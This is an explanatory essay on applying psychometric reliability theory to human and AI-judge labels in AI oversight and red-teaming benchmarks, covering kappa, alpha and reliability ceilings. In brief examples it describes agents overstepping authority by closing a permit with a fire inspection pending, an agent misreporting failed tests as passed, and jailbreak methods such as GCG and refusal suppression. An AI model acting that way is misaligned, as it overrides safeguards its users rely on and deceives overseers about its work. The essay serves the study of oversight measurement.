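# Reliability ceilings on AI oversight benchmarks and what psychometrics says about them

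## Human labels, detectors and measurement error

Benchmarks for AI oversight test how well an automatic detector recognises unsafe or unwanted behaviour by an AI system. The detector may be a monitor that watches an agent at work, a classifier, or a second language model acting as judge. It reads a transcript of an agent's run, a conversation or a single response, and returns a verdict or a score. The benchmark's builders have human raters label the same transcripts, then count how often the detector matches them. The raters often disagree with each other, which limits the score that any detector can get. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, have worked on such limits for more than a century.

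*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in simulated jobs where a user presses them to overstep their authority. In one sample transcript, an agent checks the records for a building permit and finds that a fire-safety inspection is still pending, but it closes the permit anyway after the user tells it to keep things moving. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each complete transcript and labelled it safe or unsafe. To check the model's labels, two people labelled each of 160 transcripts, and they disagreed on 32.

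On each of those 32 transcripts, one reader calls the run unsafe and the other calls it safe, so whether the judge's verdict counts as an error depends on which reader's label the benchmark keeps. The two readers give 320 labels across all 160 transcripts, and no judge could match more than 288 of them, because any verdict on a split transcript contradicts one reader. If the judge in this example matches 250 labels, or 78%, then 32 of its 70 mismatches are unavoidable. The other 38 come from 19 transcripts on which the judge contradicts both readers. Those look more like the judge's own mistakes, though the readers could both be wrong.

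Companies already rely on detectors in their daily work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for internal traffic, with probes on a model's activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and finally human responders. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's ways of measuring alignment.

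### Classical test theory

In 1904 Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens an observed correlation and how to correct for it. The body of theory that grew from this, classical test theory, starts from the idea that every observed score is a true score plus an error. Psychologists built it for people sitting tests. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies it to people marking essays, and that version carries over to transcripts almost unchanged. Write $X_{ij}$ for the label that rater $j$ gives to transcript $i$, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Then

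$$X_{ij} = T_i + E_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ is the transcript's true score and $E_{ij}$ is the error in that one label.

Uto takes the true score to be the expected score over a population of raters. For a yes/no label, this is the share of an unlimited pool of comparable raters who would call the transcript unsafe. If nine in ten would, $T$ is 0.9, so a rater who answers "unsafe" has an error of +0.1 and a rater who answers "safe" has an error of −0.9. Neither rater need have been careless, because "error" here only means distance from the pool's average.

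The theory assumes that errors average zero, that they are uncorrelated with the true score, and that two raters' errors on the same transcript are uncorrelated with each other. The first two assumptions follow from defining $T$ as the average label, since the deviations from it must then average zero for every transcript, whatever its $T$. The third requires drawing raters separately from the pool and having them work without conferring. Two colleagues who discuss a hard transcript before labelling it will tend to err in the same direction, and their labels will look more dependable than they are.

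Reliability, $R$, is the share of the variance in labels that comes from differences between transcripts' true scores:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose that half the transcripts in a benchmark have a true score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The variance of the true scores, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, is 0.16. Half of all single labels will be 1 and half 0, so their variance is 0.25. Reliability is therefore 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, and the remaining 0.09 is error variance. Reliability depends on both the raters and the transcripts. If the same people rated transcripts with true scores all near 0.5, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ would shrink and reliability would fall, even if the raters were no worse at rating.

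According to *Position* (2025), an essay on the theory behind AI testing, nearly all current AI evaluations implicitly assume this model. They usually measure an AI system, and the error comes from its answers to particular questions. Oversight labelling measures a transcript instead, and the error comes from particular raters' judgements of it. A benchmark can therefore have two different reliabilities, one for telling transcripts apart and one for telling AI systems apart, and a high value for one does not imply a high value for the other.

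The "true score" $T$ is the average of many raters' judgments, which can be wrong. If the whole pool misreads a transcript in the same way, the misreading shifts $T$ and does not count as error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. For labels on transcripts, "consensus score" is a more accurate name for $T$.

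### One label, the consensus and the fact

A detector's score can mean at least three things, depending on whether the detector is compared with one rater's label, the consensus score, or the truth. Benchmark reports often use "human labels" or "ground truth" for any of the three.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay inside the boundaries of an assignment, compared its AI judge with human experts in two audits. The first used the majority verdict of five experts on each of 100 transcripts. All five agreed on 68 transcripts, and the judge matched them on 67 of these. It disagreed with the majority mainly on the other 32, where the experts were split. A majority of five gives a rough estimate of the consensus score, but it hides how divided the experts were. A 5–0 vote suggests a consensus score near 1 and a 3–2 vote suggests one near 0.6, yet the majority label records both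 as violations. In the second audit, on 100 new transcripts, the judge caught all 36 violations that one expert found. This is a good result, but another expert might have marked different transcripts.

Safety teams care about what actually happened, and sometimes there is a record of it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on a random 15% of calls. The log holds both the returned value and the correct one, so nobody needs to vote on whether a call was faulty. But people still have to judge whether the agent then *verified* its work. For example, some agents quietly replaced the bad number with the right one and never called the calculator again. Because deciding whether that counts takes judgment, the researchers describe their automatic detectors as "instruments,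 not ground truth".

Detectors and human annotators sometimes differ only over what a label means. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) presents a detector for agents that operate mobile phones. In one task, the user asked the agent to clear an app's cache to free up space. The detector registered a change to the file system and flagged a destructive operation. The human annotators called the step safe because the user had asked for it and deleting a cache is reversible. What happened on the phone is not in dispute, so neither label can be called wrong until someone defines what "unsafe" covers.

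Psychometricians call the correlation between a measure and the criterion used to judge it a validity coefficient. For a detector, the criterion may be any of the three. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that this check requires a trustworthy outside criterion, and that the lack of one is often the whole difficulty. Benchmark builders use human labels mostly because they have nothing better, which is a fair reason, but the labels can still be wrong.

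### Measures of agreement and accuracy

The calculator experiment also provides a small table for trying out the usual measures. One detector credited an agent with verification whenever it repeated an earlier calculation. A human reviewer also judged 81 transcripts for verification, and Adeniji and colleagues' counts work out as follows.

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: did not verify | Total |
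|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: did not verify | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The two agree on 67 of 81 transcripts, or 83%. A detector that always answered "did not verify" would do better, agreeing on 75, or 93%.

Cohen's kappa is a correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that the two would reach by chance if each gave out labels at random in its usual proportions:

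$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is 0.76, because most answers on both sides are "did not verify", and kappa is 0.29. The detector that always outputs "no" has a kappa of zero. The phi coefficient, called the Matthews correlation coefficient in machine learning, is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, and it is 0.33 in this table.

Sensitivity is the share of positive transcripts that the detector flags, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Specificity is the share of negative transcripts that it does not flag, here 63 of 75, or 84%. The reviewer decided which transcripts in this table count as positive, so both figures would change with a different reviewer. They measure how accurately the detector identifies true verification only if the reviewer was right.

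Many detectors return a graded suspicion score instead of a verdict. Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for these detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.75 here.

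The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a family of estimates of the reliability of labels, which researchers need because they cannot observe $T$ directly. An ICC compares how much labels vary between transcripts with how much they vary within a single transcript. Some versions describe one rater's label and others the mean of several raters' labels. In the earlier example, with consensus scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ICC is 0.64 for a single label and 0.78 for the mean of two raters. Kappa between two raters in that example is also 0.64, because kappa and the single-label ICC estimate nearly the same thing when raters use each label equally often.

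The kappa between the detector and the reviewer was 0.29. If anything, this figure is too high, because the reviewer could see the detector's labels while working and often confirmed them all in one step. But when Adeniji and colleagues had two further annotators label a random sample without seeing any labels, the kappa between them was also 0.29. The detector has a clear fault, since it counts an agent stuck in a loop as an agent checking its work, but even without that fault it would have had trouble scoring well against labels that people agree on so little.

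### The limit in short

If labels have reliability $R$, no detector's score can have a correlation with them above $\sqrt{R}$, a limit called the reliability ceiling. Uto derives it for essay scoring, but the argument applies whatever the raters are reading. It does require that the detector's score be uncorrelated with the raters' individual errors. A detector trained to reproduce one rater's quirks could exceed the limit when scored against that same rater, without being any more accurate.

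The ceiling limits a detector's correlation with the labels, but does not by itself limit its correlation with the truth. In the earlier benchmark, half the transcripts have a consensus score of 0.9 and half 0.1. If the first half are all unsafe and the second half are all safe, a detector that sorts them perfectly has a correlation of 1 with the truth. It still disagrees with one rater's labels on a tenth of the transcripts, so its correlation with those labels is 0.80, exactly the square root of 0.64. The missing 0.20 comes from errors in the labels, and improving the detector would not remove it.

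Reaching the ceiling also does not prove that a detector is right. The labels in this example would have the same reliability of 0.64 if most raters had overlooked the same kind of harm, and a detector that caught it would then score lower for doing so.

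## Deciding what the label is supposed to measure

A benchmark's builder has to choose what the label measures before calculating its reliability, because the reliability formula counts every departure from the consensus score as error, which makes sense only for some labels. Suppose three of five raters call a chatbot's answer harmful and two do not. If the builder wants to know whether the answer contains a working recipe for a poison, at least two of the raters are wrong, and a chemist could determine which. If the builder wants to know how acceptable the public finds the answer, the disagreement is part of what the benchmark should measure, and a detector that outputs 0.6 does better than one that outputs only "harmful".

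### Facts, inferences and norms

A benchmark builder can check whether an agent deleted a file by comparing the files before and after the run, and may not need raters. If raters do label a fact like this and disagree, at least one of them has misread the transcript.

"Did the agent intend to deceive the user?" is harder, because logs don't record intentions. Suppose an agent reports that all the tests passed when two had failed. The report is false, but the agent may have lied, misread the output or lost track of it during a long run, and two careful raters can disagree about which. There may still be a right answer, in which case their disagreement is error, but closer reading won't remove it if the evidence is missing. The benchmark's builders can plant cases whose answer they already know. Or they can ask a question that raters can check in the log, such as whether the agent's written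 reasoning mentioned the failed tests before it reported success. Raters will agree more on that question, but it misses any agent that deceives without writing its reasons down.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on visual software engineering, reports how often two reviewers agreed when labelling the same 32 runs. The reviewers agreed on all 32 about whether the agent ever observed the relevant behaviour of the interface, and on 28 about whether it checked the interface again later. They agreed less about the stages of the agent's work, especially "interpretation" and "diagnosis". Many of those disagreements were over whether to write "not observed" or "unknown".

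Whether a response is harmful is a normative judgment, so raters who know everything about the response can still disagree because they hold different standards. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is asked to write fake news. It writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The model did roughly what the request asked, but nobody would be fooled. The label depends on the definition, as it does for the cleared cache in *OS-Sentinel*.

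A single label often mixes all of these. In the building-permit run described earlier, the record shows that the agent closed a permit while an inspection was pending. Raters have to infer whether the agent took the user's message as real authorisation, and they need a norm to decide whether such a message would excuse it. If two raters disagree about whether the run was "unsafe", they could be disagreeing about the inference or the norm, and their labels alone are not enough to tell which.

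### What counts as a successful attack

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Wan and colleagues searched major computing conferences in June 2025 and reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the outputs.

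The researchers then tested how much this matters. They ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection. One attack, GCG, adds a machine-optimised string to the request. The other suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. Eight detectors scored all 2,080 responses: a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o as judge. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand.

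GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3 according to the hand labels, while the detectors' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight detectors agreed on 89% of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses hand-labeled as successes.

Part of the variation came from the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same ratings. For another judge, which used a 0–10 scale, changing the cutoff barely affected the rate because the scores clustered at the two ends.

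The choice of detector could also change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier put GCG's success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, which makes Llama-3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. The hand labels showed little difference between the two models. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

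The two gaps also have different causes. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the hand labels did not count, and 32 of these were refusals according to the phrase list, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool processes the response without the request and flags the mention of a bomb, which is a mistake under any definition of harm. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. These misses may come partly from a different definition of what counts. The detectors agreed on larger differences, and all of them rated the refusal-suppressing attack at least 58 percentage points above GCG.

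The hand labels all come from one person, the first author, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. The best detector had a kappa of 0.81 with these labels and the worst had 0.21, but nobody knows what kappa a second human would have had. If it were about 0.8, the best detector would already agree with the first author as well as another person does.

### Agreement in red-team datasets

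Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined and asked the attackers how well they had made the assistant "say something bad". Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same five-point scale. Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker as well raised it to 0.55. The attackers may have been answering a slightly different question, since they knew what they had been trying to get and the reviewers had only the conversation.

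More recent figures are mostly higher. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86 among three annotators on 100 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across models, languages and questions. Annotators disagreed on 2.5–4.7% of harm labels, depending on the language, and on none of the refusals. The perfect agreement on refusals is weaker evidence of reliability because the annotators were checking flags that a program had already set.

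*Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red-teaming across languages and countries, shows how much one rater's habits can affect measured agreement. Two human coders and a GPT judge had a kappa of 0.962 on the American sample and 0.650 on the Indian one. One coder for India scored much more conservatively than the other. With a cutoff of 3 instead of 4, kappa rose to 0.985. The coders evidently saw much the same differences between responses but used different thresholds. A builder should fix the cutoff in advance, because choosing it after seeing the labels will inflate the agreement.

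The tasks, scales and samples all differ, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.86 does not show that raters have improved. *JailMeter* treats its 0.86 as confirmation that its criterion is objective, but raters could also reach that figure by applying a bad criterion consistently.

### Noise or real variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls differences between plausible labels "human label variation", as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank sorts the ways of handling this variation into two groups. The first aims to resolve it by taking a majority vote or removing items with low agreement. The second keeps every rater's label and uses the full distribution of labels to train and test models.

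Averaging makes sense when the question has one right answer and raters make independent mistakes, because the mistakes then tend to cancel. Removing disputed items is harder to defend. In *ScopeBench*'s first audit, dropping the transcripts the experts disagreed on would have raised the judge's score above 98% by excluding the cases where it did poorly.

When a label is supposed to measure norms, averaging the ratings can discard information the builder wanted. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about AI harm, repeats a warning that treating disagreement as noise can leave AI systems reflecting a narrow set of values. In the DICES safety ratings, raters' demographics predicted part of the disagreement, which is some evidence that the differences are real. Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists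 failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate.

Keeping every label means keeping some that are simply wrong, and Plank lists telling errors from real variation among the open problems. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework that allows either one truth shared by all raters or a separate truth for each, with a diagnostic for which fits a given task better. That seems the right way to frame the dispute, because raters may have no shared truth about whether a comment is offensive, even though there is one about whether a file was deleted.

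Both camps tend to assume that each rater has one answer in mind. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater finds more than one answer reasonable, usually because the transcript lacks context or the instructions are vague. Most labelling tasks force such a rater to pick one answer, so the label doesn't show that the rater found others reasonable too.

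A little algebra shows what gets lost. For one transcript, let $a$ be the share of raters who would accept only "harmful", and $b$ the share who would accept either answer. Let $f$ be the chance that a rater in the second group picks "harmful" when forced to choose. Then

$$\text{share who pick "harmful"} = a + fb$$

$$\text{share who find "harmful" reasonable} = a + b$$

Suppose half the raters label an item "harmful". Half may be sure that it is harmful and half sure that it is not, so $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. Or all of them may think the instructions allow both answers and pick at random, so $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $f = 0.5$. The labels look the same in both cases, but the share of raters who find "harmful" reasonable is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. That difference matters to anyone who wants to block whatever could reasonably count as harmful. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced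 choices are not enough to distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify how to resolve the doubt, for example with a "maybe" option.

This can lead a team to pick the wrong detector. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' method, which lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The human raters in these datasets had only given forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how many would have accepted a second answer. The size of the loss depends partly on that assumption.

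### Asking the same rater twice

When two raters disagree, either they hold different views or at least one of them would answer differently on another day. One label per rater cannot separate these possibilities, but a repeat label can. The error term from classical test theory splits into two parts:

$$E_{ijt} = D_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the lasting difference between rater $j$'s view of transcript $i$ and the consensus score, and $e_{ijt}$ is the part that changes from one occasion $t$ to the next. If the rater labels the transcript again after forgetting the first answer, $D_{ij}$ stays the same and only $e_{ijt}$ changes. If there were no lasting differences between raters, they would disagree with their own earlier labels as often as they disagree with each other.

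In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, including spotting offensive language, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. They contradicted each other 33% of the time and themselves 26% of the time. Most of the disagreement between people would therefore have appeared even if they had all held the same views. The researchers had picked items that earlier raters disagreed on, so both rates should be lower on an ordinary dataset.

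Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) look steadier. They compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, and when they rated the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Correlations between raters ranged from just 0.445 for meaning to 0.688 for form. Together, these results suggest lasting differences of opinion, but an average change and a correlation are not directly comparable. If most ratings are close together, a shift of 0.3 points may be large relative to their spread. Correlating each rater's first and second ratings would give a fairer comparison.

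An unstable label may come from a careless rater or from a careful one who is torn over a borderline transcript. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate subjective items, where raters disagree with each other but stay consistent, from ambiguous ones, where individual raters waver. To test this, two researchers sorted the items by hand, but their kappa with each other ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories did not explain the agreement rates. Easy items are a better check on attention. The study of paired responses included some identical pairs, which an attentive rater should notice. A rater who gets those right but wavers on hard transcripts is probably not careless.

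Few researchers collect repeat labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported them among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. In many of those studies, raters repeated the items within the same session, when they may still have remembered their first answers.

### What to write down before labelling

The instructions should specify exactly what the rater is judging. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared individual raters' safety labels with a reference set and found that some had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the model's response. Clearer instructions would fix that. Other raters marked a response unsafe because it deflected a dangerous question or asked a follow-up question. The policy did not cover either case, so its owners have to decide how raters should treat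 them.

Wan and colleagues wrote a rule that shows the level of detail needed. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counts as a success if it agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes do not count. Refusals and off-topic answers count as failures, and so does a reply that agrees to explain how to make a bomb but then gives a recipe for sauce. The first author drafted the rule after labelling 520 pilot responses and finalized it before labelling the real ones.

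The builder should also name the population of raters, because a different pool may have a different consensus score. If the target is a company's written policy, the raters should be people trained to apply it. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that raters labelling toxic language agreed only moderately without written criteria and considerably more with them. Some of that gain presumably comes from raters setting aside their own opinions, which are what the labels should capture if the target is public opinion. Raters' knowledge also matters. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may be unable to spot a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

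Finally, raters need a rule for unclear cases. They should have separate options for "the transcript does not show this" and "the instructions allow both answers", because the first problem requires more evidence and the second requires a better rule. The builder must also decide how unclear transcripts will count in a detector's score. A team that sends every doubtful run to a human reviewer might count them as positives, while a team measuring how often an agent misbehaves might report them separately. If the builder publishes each rater's original label, as Plank recommends, later users can apply a different rule without relabelling the transcripts.

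## Measuring how well the raters agree

Once there is a labelling rule, the builder needs to measure how consistently people apply it. Two or more raters label some of the same transcripts, and the builder calculates an agreement coefficient from their answers. The builder uses that coefficient in place of reliability, $R$, in the formula for the highest score a detector can reach. A careless agreement study therefore makes this ceiling too high or too low.

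### Drawing and labelling the sample

Only part of a benchmark needs more than one label per transcript. The builder can choose that part at random and have one rater label each of the remaining transcripts. Random selection matters because agreement depends on the transcripts as well as the raters. In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at risky points in a task and had people label 243 of their next steps. They deliberately included many steps on which five AI judges had disagreed, including 46 of the 84 that people labelled for safety. This is a sensible way to find weak spots in a rubric, but if the cases that divide AI judges also divide people, human agreement would be higher on the whole benchmark than in the sample. A builder who samples this way should calculate agreement separately for cases that divided the AI judges and cases that didn't, then weight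 each group by its share of the benchmark.

The raters should work alone and see nothing that hints at an answer. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this well in a study of agents that operate phones. Two people who work in product operations decided whether each agent had taken a safe action, taken an unsafe one, or failed to do anything useful. They saw the user's instruction, the history, the screenshot and a rule about what the agent could do without asking, but not the model's name, the reference label, the automatic score or each other's answers. The researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes, and they reported 158 representative outputs separately from 40 borderline ones.

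*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a visible label can sway people. Five reviewers audited the labels that an automatic pipeline had given to 1,000 synthetic transcripts. They changed the "failure mode", the kind of unsafe behaviour involved, on 67 of the 497 unsafe transcripts, or 13%. When three annotators independently chose a failure mode for 50 of these transcripts, 33% of their choices differed from the final label. For the source of the risk, which has fewer categories, the two figures were 13% and 15%. The audit and the independent annotation used different samples, so visible labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who sees a plausible label has little reason to look for a better one, especially when several categories nearly fit.

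Agreement has to be measured on the labels the raters gave before any discussion or adjudication. These steps usually improve the final labels, but they also inflate agreement, even when some disputes stay open. If every dispute is resolved, agreement will be 100% however much the raters originally differed. Shang and colleagues kept the two sets of labels separate so they could use the adjudicated ones to score detectors and the original ones to measure agreement.

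Builders should also say how many disputed transcripts they removed. Shang and colleagues dropped eight of 251 sampled items because the request was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. Seven of the eight came from the 84 items that people had sorted by type of action. Removing those seven had a limited effect on raw agreement, which would have been 72% instead of the reported 78% even if the raters had disagreed on all of them.

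The last step is an interval. A rough 95% interval for kappa, with $n$ transcripts, is

$$\kappa \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

with $p_o$ and $p_e$ as in the formula for kappa. For Tang and colleagues' 158 outputs, kappa was 0.78 and this formula gives 0.70 to 0.87. They used a bootstrap instead, which means drawing a new sample from the data many times, recalculating kappa each time and taking the middle 95% of the results. It gave 0.69 to 0.87. They redrew whole test cases rather than single outputs, because several agents may have faced the same case and their outputs are not independent. On the 40 borderline outputs kappa was 0.75, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.91. That is too wide to tell whether the borderline outputs were any harder to label.

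### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who both label every sampled transcript with unordered categories. It estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, so the first rater has to be the same person throughout. In Shang and colleagues' study, each item went to three people from a pool of six, and there was no fixed "first rater". Designs like this need a coefficient that pools everyone's label frequencies. Fleiss's kappa works if every transcript has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also handles unequal numbers and ordered scales, which makes it the safer default. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from pairing labels at random:

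$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Shang and colleagues' three raters all agreed on the safety of 70 of 84 actions and split two to one on the other 14. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree on each split action, so $D_o$ is 14 × ⅔ ÷ 84, or 0.11. The reported alpha of 0.76 implies that $D_e$ is 0.46.

A builder who asks raters several questions should calculate a coefficient for each. Shang and colleagues also report a single alpha of 0.74 for all their items, above the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as a minimum for tentative conclusions. The items covered three questions, each with its own set of answers, and the figure matches what one gets by pooling all twelve answers into one set. Two labels drawn at random from that set usually answer different questions, which pushes $D_e$ up to 0.89 and raises alpha. Calculating $D_e$ within each question and then averaging gives an overall alpha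 of about 0.65, just below the threshold. Alpha is 0.76 for safety, 0.73 for the type of action and 0.51 for whether the agent's reasoning recognised the risk, and these separate values are more useful than either overall figure.

On an ordered scale, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha both work this way. With the common squared weights for kappa, a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Shang and colleagues graded recognition of risk on four ascending levels but used the unordered version of alpha, which treats a disagreement between the third and fourth levels the same as one between the first and fourth. If most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels, the ordinal alpha would be higher than 0.51.

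Some researchers count scores within one point of each other as agreement, which can overstate agreement on a short scale. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents complete authorised tasks that look risky and refuse unauthorised tasks that look routine. People scored the helpfulness of each run from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly in 50% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 68%. Two people picking scores at random, with every score equally likely, would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The benchmark counts a score of 2 or more as a pass, so when two scores are at least two points apart, one is a pass and the other a fail. In at least 32% of comparisons, therefore, the raters disagreed about whether the agent had passed.

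The benchmark's AI judge came within one point of a human's helpfulness score 91% of the time, far more often than two humans came that close to each other. Yang and colleagues calculated the two figures from different sets of annotations, so the judge may not be the more consistent rater. But anyone relying on its scores should want to know why the figures are so far apart.

Missing labels need a rule too. Alpha uses whatever pairs of labels exist and ignores transcripts with only one label, which is harmless if the gaps are random. But if raters skip the hard transcripts, agreement will look better than it is. Giving raters an "unclear" option, and counting it as an answer, avoids this. AI judges can also leave labels missing. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) got no readable answer from a judge on 20 of 720 requests. They repeated those requests, recovered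 19 answers, and recorded the last one as missing instead of as a "no".

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual choice, and the builder should state which version they used. For yes/no labels from a pool of raters, the single-label ICC, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly equal, so any of them can serve as $R$.

### The trace-detector audit

The calculator experiment by Adeniji and colleagues is a good test of these rules. In the earlier table, the detector and the reviewer disagreed on 14 of 81 transcripts. Only the detector recorded verification by the agent in 12 of these, and only the reviewer did in the other 2, where the agent explained why the calculator was wrong but never redid the calculation.

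The 83% agreement shrinks to a kappa of 0.29 because chance agreement is so high. The detector answered "verified" 16 times and the reviewer 6 times, which gives

$$p_e = \frac{16}{81} \times \frac{6}{81} + \frac{65}{81} \times \frac{75}{81} = 0.015 + 0.743 = 0.758$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.827 - 0.758}{1 - 0.758} = 0.29$$

Krippendorff's alpha for the same table is 0.27, so changing the coefficient makes little difference here. The uncertainty in kappa is much larger than that difference, with the rough formula giving an interval from −0.05 to 0.63. Even that interval may be too narrow, because 10 of the 14 disagreements involved a single agent, nemotron-3-ultra, and a different mix of agents could have produced quite a different kappa.

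This kappa measures agreement between a detector and a person, so it cannot serve as $R$. $R$ has to come from people labelling independently of each other and of the detector.

It is also a doubtful measure of how well the detector matches a person's own judgment. The one-step confirmations covered 67 of the 90 transcripts reviewed, and the table contains exactly 67 agreements. If each confirmation counted as a label for verification, then all the agreement came from confirmations, and the reviewer overruled the detector on all 14 transcripts where they answered separately. However, the selection of transcripts may have lowered agreement, because the reviewer chose them partly from the detectors' flags, which probably brought in more difficult cases than a random draw would have.

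A builder needs to compare the detector's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and the audit's appendix allows this. Two annotators who saw no labels judged 40 transcripts and agreed about verification on 30, for a kappa of 0.29. This matches the detector's 0.29 only by coincidence, since the people, transcripts and comparison were different. The detector had a kappa of 0.28 with the first annotator and −0.18 with the second, the latter worse than chance. Someone who had hired only the first annotator would have concluded that the detector does as well as a person. With only 40 transcripts, the interval for the two annotators' kappa runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so their agreement could be anywhere from negligible to fairly good.

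A second detector in the audit checked whether the agent had recovered from a wrong calculator value. It matched the reviewer on all 19 comparable transcripts, but the researchers had revised it after looking at those transcripts. On the random sample, it matched the first annotator on 17 of 20 transcripts and the second on 17 of 18, with kappas of 0.32 and 0.64. Because the annotators agreed with each other on all 20 comparable transcripts, the remaining mismatches on recovery look like detector errors. Nobody can tell how many of the mismatches on verification are detector errors until people agree on what counts as verification.

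The annotators also reviewed 60 separate calculator faults and decided whether the agent had quietly replaced the bad value. Both gave a definite answer on 42 of these, and they agreed on 24, for a kappa of 0.17. In eight of the 18 disagreements, the agent had repeated the identical calculation, and the first annotator counted this as a quiet replacement even though the definition excludes it. Had that annotator applied the exclusion, the two would have agreed on 32 of 42. A practice round with feedback might have caught the problem before the real labelling began.

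### Agreement in agent-safety benchmarks

Several agent-safety benchmarks from 2026 report how often their raters agreed. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest rates. It gives agents long tasks with simulated tools, and each task has its own written criterion for safe behaviour. In one, a user asks the agent to book seats for "the product leads", and the agent has to find out who they are first. Two people labelled 216 transcripts without seeing the AI evaluator's verdicts, and they agreed on 210.

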